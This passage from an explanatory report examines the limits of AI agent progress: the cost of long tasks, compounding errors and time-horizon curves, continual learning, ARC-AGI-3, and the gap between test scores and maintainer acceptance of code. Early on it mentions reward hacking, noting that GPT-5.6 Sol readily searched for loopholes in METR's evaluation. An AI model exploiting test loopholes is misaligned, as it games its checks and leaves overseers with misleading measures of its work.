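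Longer tasks cost more to build. Suppose a lab pays a professional $120 an hour to complete each task once, to check that it is possible and that the tests work. A 40-hour task would cost $4,800, and 50,000 of them, about the number of maths problems in these experiments, would cost $240 million. A company that spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute could afford that. The same number of projects that each take a person a year, or about 2,000 hours, would cost $12 billion.

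Labs can cut costs by using an existing program as the answer key, as in MirrorCode, and by having AI write many of the tasks and tests. Quality may then be a bigger problem than price. If a test has a loophole, training rewards the model for using it, and GPT-5.6 Sol readily looked for loopholes in METR's evaluation. Checking a long task for loopholes takes skilled people, and there may be no automatic test for work whose quality is a matter of judgement.

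## Errors that add up over long tasks

Even a well-trained agent makes mistakes, and a longer task gives it more chances to make one that ruins the result. In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this into an argument against language models in general, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". In an autoregressive model each token depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. If every step succeeds with probability p, the chance that n steps all succeed is

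p^n

An agent with 99% accuracy per step completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps almost never. To have an even chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake, it would need about 99.993% accuracy per step.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, name two assumptions behind this. Every step must have the same, independent chance of success, and the agent must never repair a mistake. They also turn the formula round to ask how many steps an agent can complete with a chance s of success:

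n = ln(s) / ln(p)

Raising p, the chance of getting a step right, from 99% to 99.9% extends the length of task an agent completes half the time from 69 steps to 693, though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps. So even if both assumptions hold, the formula doesn't imply a fixed limit on task length. Each halving of the error rate doubles the length, and agents stall only if the error rate stops falling.

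### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's results, with minutes of human time in place of steps. In this model an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Its chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 2^(−t/h)

where h, the 50% time horizon, works like the half-life of a radioactive substance.

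Under the model, an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't be counted on to complete a 16-hour task by doing one eight-hour task after another. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both days right.

On this model, agents are highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. An agent that completes half of 16-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks that take about 5 hours, 99% of those that take 14 minutes and 99.9% of those that take just under a minute and a half. Ord took the model's good fit as indirect evidence that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. The people METR timed did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would allow. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may have been better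 at fixing their mistakes, but METR's group also mixed stronger and weaker professionals, which alone would make the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

METR's 80% horizons are even shorter than a constant failure rate implies. METR's original paper found them to be roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas Ord's model predicts about three times. METR's first figures for GPT-5, relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), show a similar gap. The first two rows of the table use METR's older set of tasks.

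| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes |

On these figures the gap doubled in about a year, but most of that widening is probably an artefact, not a sign that agents learned to complete long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) traces it to odd failures on very easy tasks. METR's S-shaped curve predicts almost certain success on such tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fitted curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 80% horizon rose to over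 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the altered results were strictly better.

METR also tried about ten other curves. The curve that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit had the same steepness for every model. On that curve, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of a little over 8 hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half, again a factor of about five. This is fairly good evidence that the two horizons have been growing roughly in proportion.

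The 80% horizons also look too long for a different reason. Moss's forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates a task of typical difficulty for its length from one picked at random. Suppose an agent has a 98%, 80% and 20% chance of completing three tasks of the same length. The typical task meets the 80% standard, but the average chance is only 66%, so the agent needs shorter tasks to reach 80% on average. Moss estimates that this makes 80% horizons about ten times shorter. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone who gives an agent whatever work comes up. But the correction applies equally to all models, and Moss thinks it pushes forecast dates back by no more than about a year.

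### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

Hamilton (2026) let the failure rate rise or fall as a task goes on by fitting a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machines wear out. In terms of the 50% horizon it is

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1 this is Ord's model. With k below 1 the failure rate falls during the task, so an agent that gets through the beginning without failing becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. The best models had values of 0.6 to 0.9, compared with about 0.37 for people. Larger models failed less overall, but their k was no closer to the human value.

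In February 2026 Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. The change makes little difference near the 50% horizon but a large one at high reliability. The next table shows the horizons on three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. On the S-curve, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. The Weibull curve uses a k of 0.6.

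| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5 hours 9 minutes | 14 minutes |
| METR's S-curve | 3 hours 12 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Weibull | 2 hours 25 minutes | 50 seconds |

The last two curves differed even more in the fits Ord compared, by a factor of 20 at 99%. Both fit the data about equally well, and Ord called the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". More tests could distinguish the curves, but Hamilton estimates that doing so at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR has 228. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because a few broken tasks could change it completely.

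The curve behind Hamilton's result doesn't show that agents become steadier as they work. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance in each hour of a hard one. Its overall failure rate is 30% in the first hour but only 12% in the sixth, even though it has become no more reliable on either kind of task, because nearly all the attempts that survive that long are on easy tasks.

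### Random slips or tasks out of reach

Running an agent several times on the same task shows how much of its failure is due to chance. If every failure were random, the results on a task would often be mixed. But Fithian's re-analysis of METR's data, cited by Zhao, found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent.

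In a second 2026 study, Merlet Echavarría examined how long a task can be if the agent must succeed four times in a row. According to Zhao, the 50% horizon for four successes was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for one. It would be four times shorter if the failure rate were constant and tasks differed only in length.

Agents are more consistent than their average success rates suggest, and a user who learns which tasks an agent can do will see far fewer failures. But retrying or voting doesn't help with tasks the agent always fails. Some of what looks like unreliability is a lack of ability, which has to be addressed through training.

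Zhao also used the repeated runs to estimate how the failure rate changes within a task. The main analyses gave no clear evidence that it falls, and for the five strongest models in METR's first data release it seemed to rise. This apparent rise was weaker in the newer release and disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. It also depends on the assumption that the early part of a long task is as hard as a short task.

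That assumption failed in Zhao's own experiments, which gave two small open models chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. gpt-oss-20b lost even more accuracy when the chain grew from 48 steps to 96. The largest cause was the longer list of numbers in the prompt. This is also a problem for LeCun's formula, because p can fall as n grows. But the experiments tested simple arithmetic rather than software projects, and both models were far weaker than the best agents.

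### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues found another way for p to fall. To test how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one, they gave each model everything it needed: a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Almost every model in this experiment got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake by the fifteenth turn more than half the time. Larger models lasted much longer than small ones from the same family, even though the small ones could already do each step. Accuracy per turn also fell as the conversation went on.

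To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. Even with an error-free record, models were somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that long contexts alone reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more wrong answers. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy with a long, correct record, but they still got worse when the record contained errors. This is probably because pre-training teaches a model to continue a text in the same manner, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

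Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't become less accurate after earlier mistakes. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate when all the earlier answers in the record were wrong as when they were all right. The training may have taught them to work toward the correct answer instead of a plausible continuation. Their input also no longer included their earlier reasoning, so they started each turn afresh.

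Sinha and colleagues then measured how many steps a model could complete in one turn and still be right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the models corrected none of their errors, these lengths imply an accuracy per step of about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Claude Sonnet 4, so a difference of about 0.04 percentage points led to a fivefold difference in length.

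These models date from 2025, and later ones have handled much longer tasks than a list of sums. Claude Opus 4.7 spent 14 hours reconstructing gotree, probably over many hundreds of steps, and its version failed one of 2,001 tests. If 1% of those steps had introduced lasting errors, it would almost certainly have failed far more tests. The newer models either make very few mistakes or, more likely, fix most of the ones they make.

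### What breaks the multiplication

An agent's error rate matters much less if the agent can undo its errors. Suppose it makes a harmful mistake in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of these mistakes. Only 0.1% of its steps then do lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps without any rises from 37% to 90%. If it repairs 99 out of 100, it has the same 90% chance over 1,000 steps.

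People also depend on catching their mistakes. METR mentions research that found people fail at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks. By LeCun's formula, someone with that error rate would complete 100 such tasks without a mistake only 37 to 61% of the time. People nevertheless finish projects with many thousands of steps, because they reread their work, test it and ask colleagues to check it.

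An agent doesn't have to notice its own mistakes if something else does. A failing test shows a coding agent that an edit was wrong, and a proof checker rejects an invalid step in mathematics. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after 24 steps of an arithmetic chain and set the remaining 24 as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short task. But someone or something has to supply the correct value. Telling a model to check its own answers, as Sinha and colleagues tried, didn't fully solve the problem of errors in the record.

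*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes the most extreme demonstration so far. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. A system called MAKER completed the puzzle without an error. It assigned each move to a separate set of model calls, chose the move by a vote among their answers and discarded answers that looked suspect.

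Voting works because independent mistakes rarely coincide. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and the system accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead. Even if all wrong votes agree with each other, the chance of accepting a wrong move is

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

With p = 99% and a required lead of three votes (k = 3), the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in a million, which gives a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle. Raising the required lead to four votes increases that chance to 99%. Achieving the same result with k = 3 would take a much more accurate model. The larger lead also adds relatively few calls, since MAKER spent most of its calls on the first three votes for each move.

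The calculation fails if a model tends to make the same mistake every time. Some moves in the puzzle needed many more votes than others, which suggests that the attempts shared errors. Voting also has to happen after small steps. Sinha and colleagues gained little from a majority vote on the answers to whole sums, probably because the attempts had gone wrong in different places by the end of a long sum.

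Few long tasks are as easy to split up and vote on as this puzzle, where a simple rule determines each correct move and the positions of the disks contain everything the next model call needs. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Splitting that work means passing on a summary, which can be wrong. There may also be several good next steps, so a vote doesn't identify the right one.

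Agents can check their work often when they write software with good tests, write formal proofs or recreate existing programs, and they can usually go back to an earlier version. They can't rely on these safeguards when mistakes surface months later, as in choosing a research direction, or when an action is final, such as sending a payment. In such work the model's own error rate still matters, and much of LeCun's argument still applies.

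### A barrier or a lag

The length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time (their 80% horizon) has kept growing along with the length they can complete half the time (their 50% horizon). If reliability were a barrier, 80% horizons would level off while 50% horizons kept growing. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-5, then among the best agents, had a 50% horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes in August 2025. Eight months later, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon nearly as long, at 3 hours 6 minutes.

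A gap of a factor of five is about 2.3 doublings, or a delay of 16 months if horizons double every seven months and eight months at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. The delay for 99% reliability is longer and much less certain. On the three curves in the earlier table, the 99% horizon needs between 6 and 10 doublings to reach the same length, which would take about two to three years at the recent pace and three and a half to six years at the seven-month pace.

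Unreliability therefore looks like a delay rather than a lasting barrier for work that agents can check as they go. There is less evidence for other work, since METR's tasks are all scored automatically. The odd failures on very easy tasks are also a concern, because some errors may persist however short the task is.

The lag closes only while horizons keep growing. If a shortage of chips or money stopped that growth at 40 hours, the longest tasks agents could do with 99% reliability would be those that take a person between two and 35 minutes, depending on which curve is right.

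## Learning on the job

People get better at a job by doing it, and an experienced employee is reliable partly because of months of small corrections. Agents don't improve this way because their weights, the parameters that training adjusts, stay fixed after release. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to amnesia, because a model has one memory in its weights and another in its context but can't move anything from the context into the weights. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after training, without a full retraining.

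The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that models' inability to learn on the job is a barrier. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) describes more than a hundred hours spent on AI tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. Patel rated the models five out of ten at these jobs. Their suggestions for an essay became useful after Patel had rewritten a few paragraphs for them, but they kept nothing they had learned for the next session. Patel's human editors had kept improving, mostly by noticing small things for themselves.

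Patel compared prompting a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written notes about it. No pupil would learn to play this way, however good the notes were. Patel thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared, because models could do many of a company's tasks without becoming useful employees. That would be a deployment stall, and it isn't clear that more compute would end it.

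### What context and notes can replace

New employees often need about six months to become productive, so one way for an AI to learn a job is to fit six months of experience into its context. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimated that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over six months of full-time work, roughly 1,040 hours, the text alone would come to about 2.8 million tokens, while some current models accept about a million. Video would need far more, at about a million tokens an hour.

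The memory needed is large but not unreasonable. In Llama 3 70B, an older open model, each token of context adds 320 kilobytes to the KV cache, so six months of words would take about 900 gigabytes, slightly more than three of Nvidia's B300 chips hold. Kimi K2.6, which uses memory more efficiently, would need about 100 gigabytes.

Models have also become better at finding things in long contexts. In one OpenAI test, a long conversation contains eight near-identical requests, and the model must return the response to a particular one. With 512,000 to a million tokens of text, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 73.8%. But finding a passage is much easier than acting on the lesson of a thousand small corrections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel that performance can also drop when a lab trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones.

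Beyond the context limit, agents rely on notes and searchable records. Testers at the newsletter Latent Space, who used more than 20 billion tokens of Astra before its release, reported that it stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread. That is thousands of times more than the model can read at once, so it must have relied on summaries, notes and files for nearly all of the thread. The report is an impression, not a measurement, but it would have been hard to believe in 2025, when Patel complained that Claude Code would undo a hard-won optimisation because its summary had left out the reason for it.

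Software suits this kind of memory because most of what matters is already written down. An agent can also store a skill as a program and run it again later. Other jobs depend more on judgement that nobody writes down. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Dan Biderman of the start-up Engram says that people take notes too, but also return to work the next day with a slightly different sense of where to look. Engram wants to give models that second kind of memory by training them on a company's own material.

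### Why updating the weights is hard

A model uses the same weights for many skills, so training it on something new can make it worse at things it could already do. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A version of this happened to Gemma 3 when training it on another model's maths solutions made it worse at everything else.

Feedback is also scarce. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Cursor's code-completion tool, the best-known product that does learn from its users, handles more than 400 million requests a day and uses all of them to learn one thing, which suggested edits programmers accept. One client's corrections to a video editor would provide a tiny fraction of that feedback.

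In coding, labs make up for agents' slow learning by running a thousand copies of an agent on the same problem. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, Patel argues that computer use has improved more slowly than coding, even though its results are easy to check, because labs can't easily do the same on real websites. Amazon, for example, would block a thousand agents that kept going through its checkout. Labs can build copies of websites, but nobody can rerun a court case or an election campaign to find out which decision won it.

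Separate weights for each user would also be expensive to serve, because each read of the weights from memory would generate tokens for only one user instead of many. The rack running Kimi K2.6 in the earlier example would generate about 1,150 tokens a second for one user with a private version, instead of 667,000 for 869 users, making each token about 580 times as expensive. For another model, DeepSeek V3, it is most efficient to serve more than 2,400 conversations at once, according to a summary of a Dwarkesh Podcast episode. A large company could supply that many by itself, but an individual could not. The usual compromise is to keep the shared weights unchanged and train a small add-on for each customer.

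### The doubters of 2025

Patel was one of four prominent people who argued in 2025 that agents lacked something important, though they disagreed about what. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel pointed out that the labs were paying for practice environments that taught models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. Patel argued that this money was wasted if models could soon learn such things on the job, and that human-level AI was not close if they couldn't.

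Six months later, Patel had largely answered this argument. Patel argued that practice in artificial environments produces an agent competent enough to be sent into real work, where it can start learning from experience. By November 2026, Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, because AI that is very good at AI research could find the missing methods itself (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Patel has not withdrawn the original complaint, however, and said of GPT-6, "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor" (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

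Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, saw several problems rather than one big missing idea. In an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that agents were not intelligent enough, were poor at using computers and could not remember what people told them. He called these problems "tractable" but said that fixing them would take about a decade. He compared a model's context to a person's working memory, and said that models had no equivalent of sleep, when the brain turns some of the day's experience into lasting change. Fortune (2025) quoted his view that the field was at an "intermediate stage", with amazing models that still needed a lot of work.

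In December 2025 Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and by March he had practically stopped writing code by hand, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026). In May he joined Anthropic's pre-training team. The agents that took over his coding still had fixed weights, so that work did not require the kind of memory he had found missing, though other work may still require it.

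Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, was more worried about generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In the interview, transcribed as *Ilya Sutskever*, he suggested that models do much better in tests than in practice partly because researchers take ideas for training tasks from the tests. He compared such a model to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice, but has a less impressive career than a talented student who practised for 100.

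If Sutskever is right, updating weights during use would not help much, since each lesson would apply only to situations very similar to the one it came from. The open mathematics problems that models solved in 2026 are evidence against a strong version of this view, because nobody can train a model on the answer to an open problem. But models can practise mathematics on millions of problems with checkable answers, and Sutskever would expect them to do well under those conditions.

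Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the broadest objection to current language models. As Patel restated the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, a language model learns what a person would say next and therefore depends on human ideas. A system that learned from its own experience would not need a separate training phase, because it would learn all the time, as animals do. If he is right, longer contexts and more frequent retraining would be patches to the wrong design.

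Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build such a system. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its understanding of the world. Sutton estimates that language models account for about a quarter of intelligence. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small number of little-used units in the network.

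The published evidence for that method, continual backpropagation, shows that it keeps a network able to learn. Any continual learner needs this, but it does not by itself stop the network from forgetting what it learned before. In a 2024 study that Sutton co-wrote, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, an ordinary network learned to tell pairs of image classes apart, one pair after another. Its accuracy on new pairs fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, and continual backpropagation prevented this decline. Oak Lab's target, a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, is also very far from anything that exists.

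### Whether ordinary engineering is enough

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to Patel that this was a systems problem rather than a learning problem. Lambert expected better ways to give models the right context in 2026, and by 2027 something that would feel to users like rapid adaptation. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger thezvi likewise thought that missing context and trouble with particular tasks limited agents outside coding more than a lack of intelligence did.

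Labs could also retrain models so often that the difference stops mattering. In a comment on Patel's essay, reproduced alongside it (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo described labs training models on recent work experience every week, and later every day, until a better method replaced this clumsy one. He gave even odds of human-like continual learning by the end of 2028. Labs already release models in quick succession, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 in or just before the second half of 2026. Frequent releases can pass on general skills, but a lab can't put one company's private billing rules into a model that the company's rivals also use.

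In another comment there, Ryan Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job matters but saw no difference in kind between how people and models do it. He argued that people adjust when they notice that something went well or badly, and that reinforcement learning can adjust models in the same way. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but both are improving. Greenblatt also thought that other weaknesses mattered more in most useful work. In mid-2025, agents could not match what a programmer did in three hours, which is too little time to learn much about a project.

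Greenblatt estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10^23 FLOP of computing in a lifetime. A training run of 10^27 FLOP is more than 3,000 times as large, so a model that learned as efficiently as a person would quickly become far better than any person. Greenblatt took this as a reason to expect AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as people do.

Some people at Anthropic expected a solution much sooner. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems, and the researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel's remark about the video editor suggests that the problem remains unsolved, at least in a public product. But Greenblatt's point about priorities has held up well, since time horizons in software grew about elevenfold in 13 months without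 a solution.

### Writing experience into the weights

Patel's June 2026 essay gives most attention to on-policy self-distillation, which uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher has the full record of a working session in its context. The student has the same weights but no record, and attempts a task from that session. At every token the training program compares the probabilities that the two give to each possible next token, and adjusts the student's weights to bring them closer. In one common version it minimises the sum, over all positions in the student's attempt, of

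Σ S(w) log₂(S(w) / T(w))

where S(w) is the student's probability for token w, T(w) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens.

Suppose a client likes clips that open with the guest's answer. The student assigns this opening a probability of 20% and the host's question 80%. The teacher, which has access to the client's corrections, assigns them 90% and 10%. That choice contributes about 2 bits to the sum. Where the student and teacher agree, the contribution is zero and does not change the weights. Reinforcement learning produces one score for a whole attempt, whereas this method gives feedback at every token and needs no automatic grader. It also avoids training the model to reproduce the session, most of which is not worth remembering.

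The teacher can pass on only what the model learned in context during the session. Once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its attempt follows a path the teacher would never have taken, so comparing it with the teacher becomes less useful. Patel mentions a variant in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the mistake onwards. Patel pictures an agent in late 2027 working beside someone for a week, after which the person approves the result and the lab trains the shared model on the week's lessons. The model would also learn any error that the person overlooked.

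More speculatively, an agent could build a simulation of its workplace and practise there overnight. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, is a small precedent. It would probably beat a human novice after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, and it plays dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one. Simulating an office accurately enough for useful practice is much harder.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin et al., 2025) tests a way to limit the damage to old knowledge. The model has a large table of memory slots, and each token uses only a few of them. To teach the model a fact, Lin and colleagues updated only the slots that the fact used much more than ordinary text did. They then measured how much worse the model became at answering general-knowledge questions.

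| Method of teaching new facts | Drop in score on older questions |
|---|---|
| Updating all the weights | 89% |
| Training a small add-on | 71% |
| Updating selected memory slots | 11% |

The model learned about as many new facts with the memory slots as with the other methods. This is a large improvement. It also shows that the add-ons labs use to save money do little to prevent forgetting while switched on. But the experiments used a small model and short facts, and learning that a client moved to Leeds is much simpler than learning to edit in the client's style.

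Google researchers have gone further and changed how the whole network learns. In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz and colleagues built a model whose blocks update at different speeds. Fast blocks update after a short stretch of text to absorb recent details, while slow blocks preserve older knowledge because they rarely change. Their models did somewhat better than standard Transformers of the same size. However, the largest had just over a billion parameters, and results at that scale often fail to carry over to frontier models.

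### ARC-AGI-3 as a test case

ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is the closest thing to a public test of learning from experience. Players get no instructions, so they have to try actions, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to win. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them. Scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. A score of 100% is well above ordinary human performance, and OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

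ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best models in the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, each scored less than 0.5% on the benchmark's games. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September 2026.

Part of this jump came from the harness that passed the games to the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost three times as high with a sixth of the output tokens.

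| Model | Official harness | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The model explains more of the jump than the harness does. With the official harness, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between Sol and Astra. However, Astra needed much less effort when it had memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at a low reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% with the official harness and 98% when it could keep its reasoning. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. It considers the official harness fairer for comparing companies and thinks a truly general AI should be able to win with it.

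Astra also learned quickly. It needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. Astra recorded its discoveries in a compact code of its own, noting where objects were and which moves to make in what order. In a separate set-up that let it run programs, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added modules for combat and moving guards as it met them. It acquired these skills during play and stored them entirely outside its weights.

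This is strong evidence for Lambert's view that good context management can produce rapid adaptation. It also seems to conflict with Patel's claim, made two months later, that quickly mastering an unfamiliar video game is one of the key things people do better than current AI. Commercial games are much longer and more complicated, so both could be right.

ARC Prize says the result is not proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, and an action always has the same effect in the same situation. Astra's weights also did not change while it played, so a new session would begin with none of its discoveries unless someone supplied the notes. A test of Patel's complaint would give an agent several hundred jobs for one demanding client, with feedback that is often vague and sometimes late, and compare its work on the last fifty with its work on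 the first fifty.

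## Performance on real work

In games like those in ARC-AGI-3, a program checks whether the player has won. In most paid work, a client or manager judges the result, often by unwritten standards, and part of the job is finding out what they want. Agents could therefore stop improving at such work while their scores keep rising on tasks that a program can check.

In October 2026, Epoch AI announced that the best models were winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty of Slay the Spire, a strategy card game that requires a long series of connected decisions. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to beat the game. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs. But Epoch AI also announced that none of six models, including Astra, could reliably do the office work of its own staff.

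### What automatic tests miss

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. An agent solves a problem if its change to the code passes a set of tests. To be accepted into the project, the change would also have to satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the shared code.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for inconsistent reviewing.

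Suppose an agent's changes pass the tests on 60 of 100 problems, and maintainers accept 24 of those changes. Dividing 24 by 0.68 gives an adjusted score of 35%, which is 25 points below the test score and close to the study's average gap of 24 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke a different part of the program or did not fix the reported problem. Newer models tended to fail in less serious ways. Claude Opus 4 got only slightly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its rejected changes worked and were badly written, whereas the older model's code had failed the tests.

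The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while people usually revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do, and thinks better instructions might remove many of the faults. The problems were also small, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average.

In judging whether progress could stall, the size of the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance matters less than whether it is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, which would mean that agents were improving less by human standards than by automatic ones. But when METR kept only models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12. The study is therefore very weak evidence that the gap was growing, though it is good evidence that the test scores were too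 high.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that project tests often check for one particular change, so they can fail a correct solution that works differently. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 of the problems, and only one problem had a change they considered valid.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests agents on ten tasks from private codebases, which models are less likely to have seen. The company licensed the code from other businesses, and the tasks include correcting a billing system and moving customers to a new one. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of attempts. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the result fits the view that unfamiliar company rules make coding harder for agents.

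### Agents as Epoch AI employees

In November 2026, Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

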